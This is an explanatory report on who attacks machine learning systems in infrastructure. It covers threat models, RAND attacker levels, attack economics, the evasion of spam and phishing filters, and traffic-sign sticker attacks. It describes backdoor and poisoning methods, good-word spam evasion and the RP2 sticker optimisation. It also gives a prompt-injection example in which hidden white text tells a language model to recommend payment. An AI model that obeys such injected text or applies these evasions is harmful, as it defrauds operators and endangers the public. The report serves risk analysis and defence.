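# Who attacks machine learning systems as they enter critical infrastructure

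## Attackers, threat models and critical infrastructure

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its rules from examples. Training on thousands of labelled pictures, messages or sensor readings produces a model that can sort new ones. Models have filtered email for about two decades, and they now help to steer cars, read medical scans and watch for faults in power and water plants. Language models, which read and write text, have begun to handle paperwork and advice in the same organisations.

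People may attack a machine learning system when it stands between them and something they want. An attacker, called an adversary in many papers, is a person, a group, a state or, since 2025, an AI agent that tries to make a system fail, misbehave or reveal information. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions over many steps. The oldest familiar example of an attacker is the spammer who rewords an advert to get past a filter. As machine learning moves into hospitals and utilities, other people have reason to attack it, and some of them can spend far more than a spammer can.

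Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport and healthcare. Much of it depends on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. In a water plant, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, switches on the pump when the level drops. An error in OT can burn out a motor or empty a reservoir, whereas an error in an office computer usually damages records. A machine learning model may flag odd patterns in the sensor data, advise the person at the control desk or, in bolder designs, set the controls itself. The developer, which builds the model or the product containing it, is often a different organisation from the operator, which runs it in a service.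 This makes it harder to settle who has to defend the model.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system and of their goals, knowledge, access and resources. Calling a system "secure" means little without one, because defenses that stop a bored teenager may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the usual vocabulary for attackers' goals. It sorts attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely use of the system. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the wrong answers the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, such as the training data or details of the model. For models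 that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on the model.

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's internal design. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, a list of how much the model's output would shift if each pixel or word changed slightly, and then change the few that matter most. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only send inputs through the ordinary interface and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. The attacker might know the model's general design but not its learned values, or hold data similar to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues write that white-box attacks rest on very strong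 assumptions, but that researchers study them to test a system against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) separates an attacker's access from the attacker's knowledge. The access capabilities it lists range from access to the whole production pipeline, through access to the training data or its labels, to the ability only to send queries. A system that returns its confidence in each answer reveals more to someone sending queries than one that returns only the answer. The list also includes the ability to manipulate what a sensor picks up, for example by placing an object in front of a camera. This requires no computer account, and anyone standing beside a road can do it to some extent.

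In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write that the research literature describes threat models in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They object that this scheme considers only the model. In a deployed system, other software prepares the model's input, and further software or a human reads its output before anything happens. They also describe "invisible systems", in which the people whose behaviour the model evaluates may not know whether, when or why it reacted. A model that monitors pump vibrations inside a utility would be an example. An outsider cannot send it ten thousand test inputs and see the outputs, so even the black-box assumption can overstate the attacker's access.

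Strategy mostly follows from the other parts, so the fourth part here is resources: people, time, money, and the tools and stolen accounts an attacker already has. The machine learning literature tends to leave resources out.

### Four attacks on a model, and the ordinary alternative

For example, an insurer might pay for a medical procedure when a model examines the scan submitted with the bill and finds the disease that the procedure treats.

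Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. For example, a dishonest clinic could alter some faint pixels in a healthy scan so that the model wrongly detects disease.

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model before use. For example, a clerk might slip several hundred healthy scans labeled "diseased" into the archive from which the insurer will train next year's model. In a more refined version, called a backdoor, the clerk also puts a small mark in the corner of each of those scans. The model learns to associate the mark with disease and works normally until the clinic submits a marked scan. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

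Attackers can steal a model in two ways. A competitor can open a customer account, submit many scans and train a copy on the model's answers. Or a thief can log in with a stolen password and download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. If the insurer has a language model summarise the clinic's covering letters, the clinic can add a line in white type on a white page telling the model to recommend payment.

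The thief with the stolen password is the only attacker in this list who exploits nothing about machine learning. He could have taken a customer database in the same way. An attack on the model exploits how it learns or processes its input, while an attack on the organisation is an ordinary intrusion into its networks, accounts or equipment, whether or not it runs a model. Vassilev and colleagues note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both, and they leave ordinary intrusions to the older taxonomies of computer security. An account of attacks on infrastructure has to include these intrusions, because they make up most of the recorded attacks there. If criminals encrypt the insurer's servers, for example, the model stops along with the payroll, though the criminals may not know the model exists.

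### Kinds of attacker and what they can spend

Ordinary criminals treat attacks as work and compare schemes as ways to make money. Extortion groups make their money by locking or stealing something and charging the victim for its return. Their income depends on how badly the victim needs to be running again, so a hospital is a better target than a photo-sharing site, whatever software each uses.

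Insiders are employees, contractors and former staff. They may have no budget and little technical skill, yet they begin with access that an outsider would need months to get. Hacktivists have a political aim and are not part of a state, or at least not openly. Publicity is a large part of what they want, so a visible nuisance can serve them as well as real damage. Competitors want the model or the know-how behind it.

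State services and the groups that work for them want information or the ability to disrupt, and several states have targeted utilities. A state-backed attacker may gain access to infrastructure now to disrupt it later, a practice called pre-positioning. A successful operation of this kind may have no visible effect for years.

RAND, an American research organisation, provides the most useful measure of attackers' resources in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each level includes the capacities of the levels below.

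| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
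| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
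| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The budget grows a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations in all. RAND's definitions don't mention hacktivists or extortion groups, but most of these groups seem to fall between OC1 and OC3 in skill and funding.

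OC3 awkwardly puts a ten-person gang with a million dollars in the same category as one angry employee, on the grounds that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A single scale has to combine access and resources in this way, but for a hospital or a utility, where many people hold keys and passwords, it is better to assess the two separately. The 32 experts RAND interviewed tended to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

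RAND made the scale only to assess the theft of model weights from companies that build the most advanced AI models. It left out the poisoning of training data, and it included prompt injection only where the injected text makes a computer run code. It also left out threats to a model's integrity and availability, which a power company would worry about first. The budgets and staffing figures apply reasonably well to other targets because they describe the attacker, but RAND's estimates of which methods work apply less well because they assume that the victim is an average technology company with commonplace defences.

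Those estimates are still useful for comparing attacks on a model with attacks on the organisation around it. For social engineering, or tricking a person into giving up access, the experts put the chance that a single operation succeeds at 60 to 80 percent for OC2 and more than 80 percent from OC3 upward. For model extraction, which recovers the model without breaking in, they put it at no more than 20 percent up to OC3 and only 40 to 60 percent even for OC5. They also agreed that estimates for the AI-specific methods were very uncertain and could change quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five levels to the design know-how of AI companies and found a similar pattern. Its experts judged that attackers at every level, including OC1, could use exposed passwords, faulty configurations, former employees and social engineering,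 because these methods rely on the defender's lapses and require little skill.

### When an attack is worth making

Being able to attack is not a reason to do it. An attack pays, in the eyes of the person considering it, when

p × B > c + q × L

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of being caught and L the loss if caught. Apruzzese and colleagues put the defender's side of this in words. With enough resources any attacker can succeed, so the purpose of security is to raise the attacker's cost, either by making the attack demand more (c) or by making failure hurt more (q × L).

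The insurer's image classifier could have first been used in a photo app, to keep banned pictures off people's pages. The table shows three attackers who might consider evading the classifier in each setting. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Setting and attacker | p | B | c | q | L | p × B | c + q × L | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo app, bored user | 0.5 | $20 | $2 | 0.1 | $10 | $10 | $3 | Yes |
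| Photo app, fraudster | 0.5 | $20 | $50 | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $60 | No |
| Photo app, state service | 0.9 | $100 | $1,000 | 0.01 | $50,000 | $90 | $1,500 | No |
| Medical billing, bored user | 0.05 | $20 | $500 | 0.2 | $20,000 | $1 | $4,500 | No |
| Medical billing, fraudster | 0.3 | $40,000 | $3,000 | 0.05 | $100,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Medical billing, state service in a quiet year | 0.6 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.02 | $5 million | $6,000 | $120,000 | No |
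| Medical billing, state service in a crisis | 0.6 | $1 million | $20,000 | 0.02 | $5 million | $600,000 | $120,000 | Yes |

In the photo app, only the bored user attacks. The fraudster could evade the filter just as easily, but his c is higher because he has better uses for his time. In medical billing, the fraudster attacks because the same trick now pays out real money. The bored user doesn't, because he has no way to submit a bill, getting one would take effort, and the penalty is now a criminal record instead of a closed account. Moving the classifier into healthcare raised B for the fraudster and raised c and L for the bored user. In a quiet year, each setting therefore has one willing attacker, but the one in medical billing is better equipped.

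The state service shows that B depends on the attacker's circumstances as much as on the system. It has no interest in insurance money, and discovery would be a diplomatic embarrassment. In a confrontation, however, disrupting hospital payments might be worth a great deal to it, and the inequality would reverse without any change to the software. An operator that judges its exposure by who attacked it last year will miss this. An attack also costs a state less than a budget of $10 million suggests. RAND points out that state attackers build tools and access once and use them many times, so each additional attack costs far less than the total spent on development.

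The table also shows a defence that doesn't require changing the model. If the insurer audits more claims by hand and doubles the fraudster's chance of being caught, from 0.05 to 0.10, the right-hand side rises from $8,000 to $13,000 and the fraud is no longer profitable.

The inequality compares an attack only with doing nothing. A fraudster has other options and will prefer the one with the widest margin, so an attack on a model can be profitable and still rare. Altering pixels leaves him $4,000 ahead in the table. If he instead submits a genuine scan from another patient, with a success rate of 0.5, a cost of $500 and the same risk of being caught, he is $14,500 ahead, even though the model has made no error. Apruzzese and colleagues report similar reasoning from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He said that computing the altered input costs little compared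 with engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious common signature. Since many simpler attacks already get through, he saw little reason to prioritize this one.

### Why many weak systems escape attack

The same arithmetic explains why most internet users come to no visible harm in a given year, even though most take poor care of their security. A weakest-link analysis, which assumes that an attacker gets in through the weakest point, would predict far more damage. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that an attacker who targets everybody at once faces a sum-of-effort defence instead. The attacker has to pay for every attempt, including the failures, so the attack must be profitable on average.

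Florêncio and Herley give the example of an attacker who finds out the names of people's dogs, because some people use them as bank passwords. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that finding one person's dog's name takes $5 worth of time, that one name in 500 opens an account, and that each opened account yields $500. Targeting a million people would cost the attacker $5 million and bring in $1 million. Those people include 2,000 profitable victims, but the attacker loses money because he cannot tell in advance who they are. Florêncio and Herley conclude that many attacks cannot be made profitable even when many profitable targets exist.

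In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) argues that the traditional rule of protecting against all attacks is entirely wrong for money-driven crime against two billion internet users. Those attackers have finite gains and real costs, so they need techniques that scale. But he considers the rule appropriate in high-assurance settings. This leaves open how far a hospital or a grid operator can rely on the economic limits that protect an ordinary internet user.

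An attacker who studies each victim individually still has to gain enough to justify the effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* shows that when value is concentrated among a few people, this attacker ignores the vast majority and looks for the few who are worth more than average.

A hospital or a utility is one of those few. An extortion group or a state service can find it without searching and needs only one success there, so it doesn't have to cover the cost of many failed attacks. The premise that attackers weigh costs still holds. An attacker who has singled out a utility will still take the cheapest way in, which often bypasses the model.

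The inequality helps work out whether a change in B, c, q or L encourages or deters an attacker, but it is poor at predicting how many attacks will occur. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to observe the trade in attack tools because the factors behind attackers' economic decisions remained unclear and unquantified. For hacktivists and states, the benefit is not monetary.

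### Three grades of evidence

Whether anybody has attacked machine learning in infrastructure depends on what counts as an attack. A recorded attack on a model is the strongest evidence of a threat to models. This is a publicly documented case in which somebody with a purpose of their own exploited how a model in service learns or processes its input. A recorded attack on an organisation is just as real, but it is evidence about networks, passwords and controllers, even if the organisation also runs a model. A laboratory demonstration shows that researchers or hired testers could make an attack work. Demonstrations against products on sale also belong in this category, because nobody with a motive to attack took the risk of doing so.

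Published lists often mix these. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines cases labelled "real-world", most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. One of its categories consists of attacks that academics carried out without malice, some against production systems, and it is unclear who would want to carry them out maliciously. Another consists of attacks that would not give a realistic attacker what they want. In the inequality, a demonstration measures p for a stated level of knowledge and access, but does not measure B, c, q or L.

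Laboratory research also concentrates on certain kinds of system. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89 percent evaluated only neural networks, 63 percent dealt with computer vision, and 80 percent ran their experiments on benchmarks, which are standard public datasets. Such results may be of little use in judging the risk to a model that reads pressure sensors behind a utility's firewall. Forecasts of real attacks have been no more reliable. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30 percent of cyberattacks by 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion). At the end of 2022 they could cite only a few recorded accounts of failures outside the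 laboratory, and in those the attackers had mostly guessed.

A count of known cases, by contrast, will understate what OC4 and OC5 attackers do. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Evasion attacks can also go unrecorded because a model fooled by an attacker looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake. The absence of recorded attacks is therefore stronger evidence against a threat from petty criminals, who are numerous and careless, than against a threat from states.

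The first grade has long been empty for network intrusion detection, in which a model watches traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a statement by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. The paper did not search for new evidence, but it adds reasons to believe the claim: outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the system does not answer their queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another too closely to alter freely. The attacks it considers practical are blind changes to the traffic, which require no knowledge of the model.

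## Spam, malware and phishing filters

Spam filters separate unwanted advertising from the mail people want. Phishing filters look for messages and web pages that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, and malware filters judge whether a program file is harmful. Each model makes one narrow decision, and a mistake usually affects one inbox or one computer. The attacker earns money from whatever gets through. People have attacked these filters for longer than almost any other machine learning system, so their attackers offer a baseline for judging those who might turn to cars, hospitals and water plants.

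### Spammers meet the first statistical filters

In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised Bayesian spam filters, which learn from a user's past mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that there were only two ways past such a filter, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones, and that spammers were trying both. His own filter still caught over 99.7 percent of spam. He was optimistic because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the jargon of their work, which differ for every recipient and which a spammer cannot find out.

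John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian spam filter POPFile, tested this idea with two attacks, which he presented at the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes both. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through. The second also added random words, but included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender see when somebody opens the message. He sent 10,000 spams to a single user, trained a second Bayesian filter on the results, and found a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter. He considered the attack impractical, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

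In a reply on a Python mailing list, under the heading *spam classification breaker*, one writer described an easier method. The spammer answers something the victim has posted publicly and quotes the whole post, which almost certainly contains words the victim's filter associates with legitimate mail. The writer had seen this done, but very rarely. It takes much more effort per victim than a bulk mailing and makes a poor sales pitch.

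In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) model spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change the adversary makes to a word in a message has a cost. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from delivery. The classifier then trains against the messages that such an adversary would send. In experiments on spam, it could greatly outperform an ordinary filter. However, the model assumes that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

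### A good-word attack with numbers

The common type of Bayesian filter is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. For a message with the words w₁ to wₙ, it computes

score = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. The first term depends on how much of the incoming mail is spam. Each word then adds its log-odds, a positive number if the word is more common in spam and a negative number if it is more common in legitimate mail.

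Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed 10 to 1. The threshold is then ln 10, or about 2.3. The table gives invented weights for four words in an advert and four harmless words a spammer might add.

| Word | Frequency | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| watches | 20 times as common in spam | +3.0 |
| cheap | 8 times as common in spam | +2.1 |
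| free | 4 times as common in spam | +1.4 |
| order | Twice as common in spam | +0.7 |
| agenda | 6 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.8 |
| meeting | 5 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.6 |
| attached | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.4 |
| thanks | 3 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.1 |

The plain advert scores 7.2, which means the odds that it is spam are 1,280 to 1, and the filter blocks it. Adding "agenda", "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score to 2.4, just above the threshold. Adding "thanks" lowers it to 1.3, and the filter delivers the message, even though it still offers cheap watches and the odds of spam are still between 3 and 4 to 1. The operator set the threshold high to avoid losing wanted mail, which also lets spam like this through.

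The spammer only needed to know roughly how the filter worked and to guess four words that office workers use more than spammers do. He could do this without knowing the filter's weights, threshold or training data. If he guessed badly, he could try other words on his own mailbox at the same provider. Each failed test cost him a fraction of a cent, and nobody was likely to punish him for it.

### How many words and how many tries

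The next year, Lowd and Meek measured the attack on real mail in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up word weights but use different training methods to set them. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

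| How the spammer picks words | Words, naive Bayes | Words, maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse | None |
| Most common words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | None |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 | None |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
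| The best good words that testing finds | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Random words backfired because so many spammers had already used them that an arbitrary dictionary word had become a slight sign of spam. The third method requires no contact with the filter, because the spammer compares word counts from public collections, such as old news articles, with those from an archive of spam.

A spammer can test for good words in two steps, seeing only whether each message is delivered and not the filter's score. He first takes a message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The result is a message that the filter only just blocks. He then adds dictionary words to this message, one per test, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word.

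Lowd and Meek also worked out when this testing is worthwhile. Sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the word list gets 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. A big provider that runs one filter for everybody is therefore worth attacking, but a personal filter hardly is, since Graham-Cumming's 10,000 messages gave him access to only one reader.

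Frequent retraining was the only effective defence they found. Before retraining, the less demanding of the two testing attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 percent for naive Bayes and by almost 100 percent for maximum entropy. After they retrained the filters on mail that included messages used in the attack, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They tested this in a single preliminary scenario, and they assumed, "and hope[d]", that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

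Retraining has its own weakness, because spammers write part of the mail a filter learns from. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam used for training. The filter came to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate mail. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent. Graham-Cumming's own poisoning attack flooded a filter with one-word spams to dilute the weight of every spam word. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or easy to defeat. He also noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters said poisoning didn't work, while those selling other kinds of filter said it did.

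A 2008 paper claimed that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. In the mailing-list post *interesting paper*, Justin Mason (2008) replied that the attack closely resembled one he had helped to publish four years earlier, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it. They may have had little reason to, since making a filter block wanted mail doesn't help them sell anything unless users get annoyed and switch it off.

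### What attackers do to working filters

Mason's remark rested on his own experience. Apruzzese and colleagues gathered evidence from companies for a similar claim, that real attackers mostly guess.

Their first case is Facebook's anti-spam system, which has four layers. The first looks for signs that a script is acting instead of a person. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of the post, which is the layer most researchers attack. A spammer has to get past all four. If he fails, he usually can't tell which layer stopped him, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a delay another. Lowd and Meek's testing method would be hard to use here, because the first layer is designed to stop thousands of automated attempts and the spammer can't trust the answers he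 gets.

The second case concerns phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then went to a security company whose image classifiers examine web pages for copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 the classifiers processed hundreds of thousands of pages aimed at the 40 most imitated domains and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these by eye to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The rest were merely unlike the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

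The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and many combined several:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlaid forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

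Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-recognition software for decades. None of the tricks requires computing a gradient, and an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to learn how. However, the sample includes only pages the classifiers were uncertain about. A carefully computed attack would aim to make the model confident that a page is harmless, and the sample would exclude any page where that worked. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

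The third case is a contest held in August and September 2021, in which security enthusiasts altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the team with 320 was narrowly the most efficient. But that team consisted of two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who drew on extensive knowledge of web code and finished on the last of the 42 days. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries and was done by day 12. The team with 9,982 queries seems to have automated the work and spent little human effort on it. The winners worked less than their finishing date suggests, since they deliberately waited to see how others did, but the query count alone is still a poor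 estimate of the effort such an attack takes.

In a contest against malware detectors, contestants with expert knowledge also easily defeated even detectors whose designers had prepared for such attacks. Researchers have paid these filters little attention. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 27 percent did not mention costs or economics.

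They therefore want threat models to include the costs on both sides. A designer would first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what it costs the attacker with what it earns. Combining this likelihood with the possible damage gives the risk, and the designer builds a countermeasure only if the risk justifies the expense. Costs should include human time and expertise, which most papers leave out. The attacker's gain may differ from the defender's loss, so each needs its own estimate. This method can justify ignoring an elaborate attack on a spam filter, but it could also justify defending a hospital against an unlikely attack, because damage is estimated separately from likelihood.

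### Do academic threat models fit real systems?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed people who build or run AI systems to find out how often companies give outsiders the access that research papers assume. Between April and July 2023, 271 people took part anonymously, and 201 of them answered all 43 questions. About 16 percent worked in healthcare, 14 percent in cybersecurity and 9 percent in the car industry. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the assumptions in published papers on six kinds of attack, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model theft.

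Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems, but the papers tended to assume that attackers had too much access. Most poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data. But about 72 percent of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, and fewer than 11 percent drew between 10 and 30 percent of it from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. Under 5 percent of respondents gave outsiders access to both the training data and later inputs, which a backdoor attack usually needs. About 4 percent gave outsiders the access to the model and inputs that white-box evasion requires, while 35 percent gave them the access needed for black-box evasion.

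The query counts did not match either. The attacks in most papers on black-box evasion needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and those in most papers on model theft needed 100 to 100,000.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |
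| No answer | 19.1% |

Most systems gave either full access or none. Research on attacks that use a limited number of queries can still be relevant, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues found that nearly 29 percent of the systems allowed at least 100 queries. The poisoning figures are incomplete, because an attacker could corrupt a model before it reached the respondents. Nearly half of them took a model from somebody else and trained it further on their own data.

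For network intrusion detection, the mismatch is probably greater. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) object to papers in which the attacker knows everything about the detector or can test it unnoticed and without limit. The detector is among the best protected machines on a network, and someone who has broken into it can bypass any other defence anyway. They propose specifying an attacker's power over each of five things: the training data, the features the model uses, the trained model, feedback from its output, and how deeply the traffic can be altered. They also worry that the number of successful attacks in the literature may persuade defenders that such detectors are unreliable.

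Researchers who study stronger attackers reasonably reply that few recorded attacks may mean that few people can recognise one. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be sure how a given phishing page was made without asking the attacker. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers varied too much to use. They add that real threat levels may be higher than their figures, because respondents could only report the routes they knew about. But they also think there may be so few incidents partly because few systems are exposed.

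Successful attacks on filters are easier to notice than attacks on most other machine learning systems. When a filter fails, a recipient often sees the spam or a customer complains to the bank, so someone learns that an attack got through, even if not how the attacker made it. A competitor can copy a model through its public interface, or corrupted training data can lie unused for a year, without prompting any complaint. The finding that attackers prefer simple tricks is therefore well supported for spam and phishing, but it is weak evidence of how they would attack a model inside a power station.

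Newer evidence adds little to the 2023 figures. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to revise the earlier figures, and the survey did not count attacks. There seems to be no incident count from 2025 or 2026 that shows whether attackers have moved beyond guessing.

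### The people who attack filters

Attackers of filters typically want money and make it from volume. They don't care which inboxes they reach, so they give up on well-defended ones. Their skill is mostly knowledge of the trade, such as which words look innocent or how web pages hide text. On RAND's scale, most of them are probably OC1 or OC2, with organised gangs at OC3. Working from outside, they can send the filter almost anything, but they often learn the result late or not at all, and they rarely see the model or its training data.

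Each attack that gets past a filter does limited harm. An unwanted advert wastes a few seconds, and a phishing page may give a thief access to someone's bank account. The provider then retrains the filter, and attackers try again. The harm is larger when the recipient works for a hospital or a utility, because one phishing message can give an intruder a first password. The damage then depends on which systems that password opens.

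## Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Anyone who can hold up a poster beside a road can change what a car's cameras pick up, whereas a spammer has to send a message to reach a filter. One altered sign also reaches every car that passes, for as long as it stays up. Errors can do more harm than in spam filtering, where the recipient can delete a message that gets through. If a model that controls the brakes errs, the car may hit someone within seconds, possibly a bystander.

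The danger depends on what the car does with the model's output. Driver assistance shows the driver a speed limit, keeps the car in its lane or adjusts the cruising speed, and the driver should correct its mistakes. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has no driver to do that, though remote staff can give it some help. Researchers have looked especially closely at traffic sign recognition, in which a model finds road signs in the camera's picture and reads them. Wang, Xie and colleagues found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offer this feature.

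### Stickers that work from many angles

Evasion is harder on a road than in an image file. Someone who edits a file can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, but a camera 40 feet away would miss such changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The attacker can't repaint the background either, and the car sees the sign from a new distance and angle in every frame. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, turned these difficulties into one optimisation problem. Their method, RP2 (short for Robust Physical Perturbations), looks for the change δ to a sign that makes this sum as small as possible:

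λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* ) ]

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen patches of the sign. The expression ‖M·δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and the weight λ sets how heavily that size is penalised. NPS, the non-printability score, compares each colour in the sticker with the colours a printer can produce, and is zero if the printer can match them all.

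The last term measures whether the attack works. f is the classifier, x is a photograph of the sign, and y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The loss J is large when the classifier's answer is far from y*. T moves the sticker with the sign, so the sticker tilts if the sign is tilted in the photograph. E is an average over many photographs, which Eykholt and colleagues took from different distances and angles and in different light. They then cropped, brightened and distorted some of them by computer. A sticker that fools the classifier in only one photograph does badly on this average.

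They ran the optimisation twice to decide where to place the stickers. In the first run, the mask allowed changes anywhere on the sign. They measured the size of the changes with the L1 norm, which favours a few concentrated changes, and this showed which areas mattered most to the classifier. In the second run, the mask limited changes to those areas and was shaped like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

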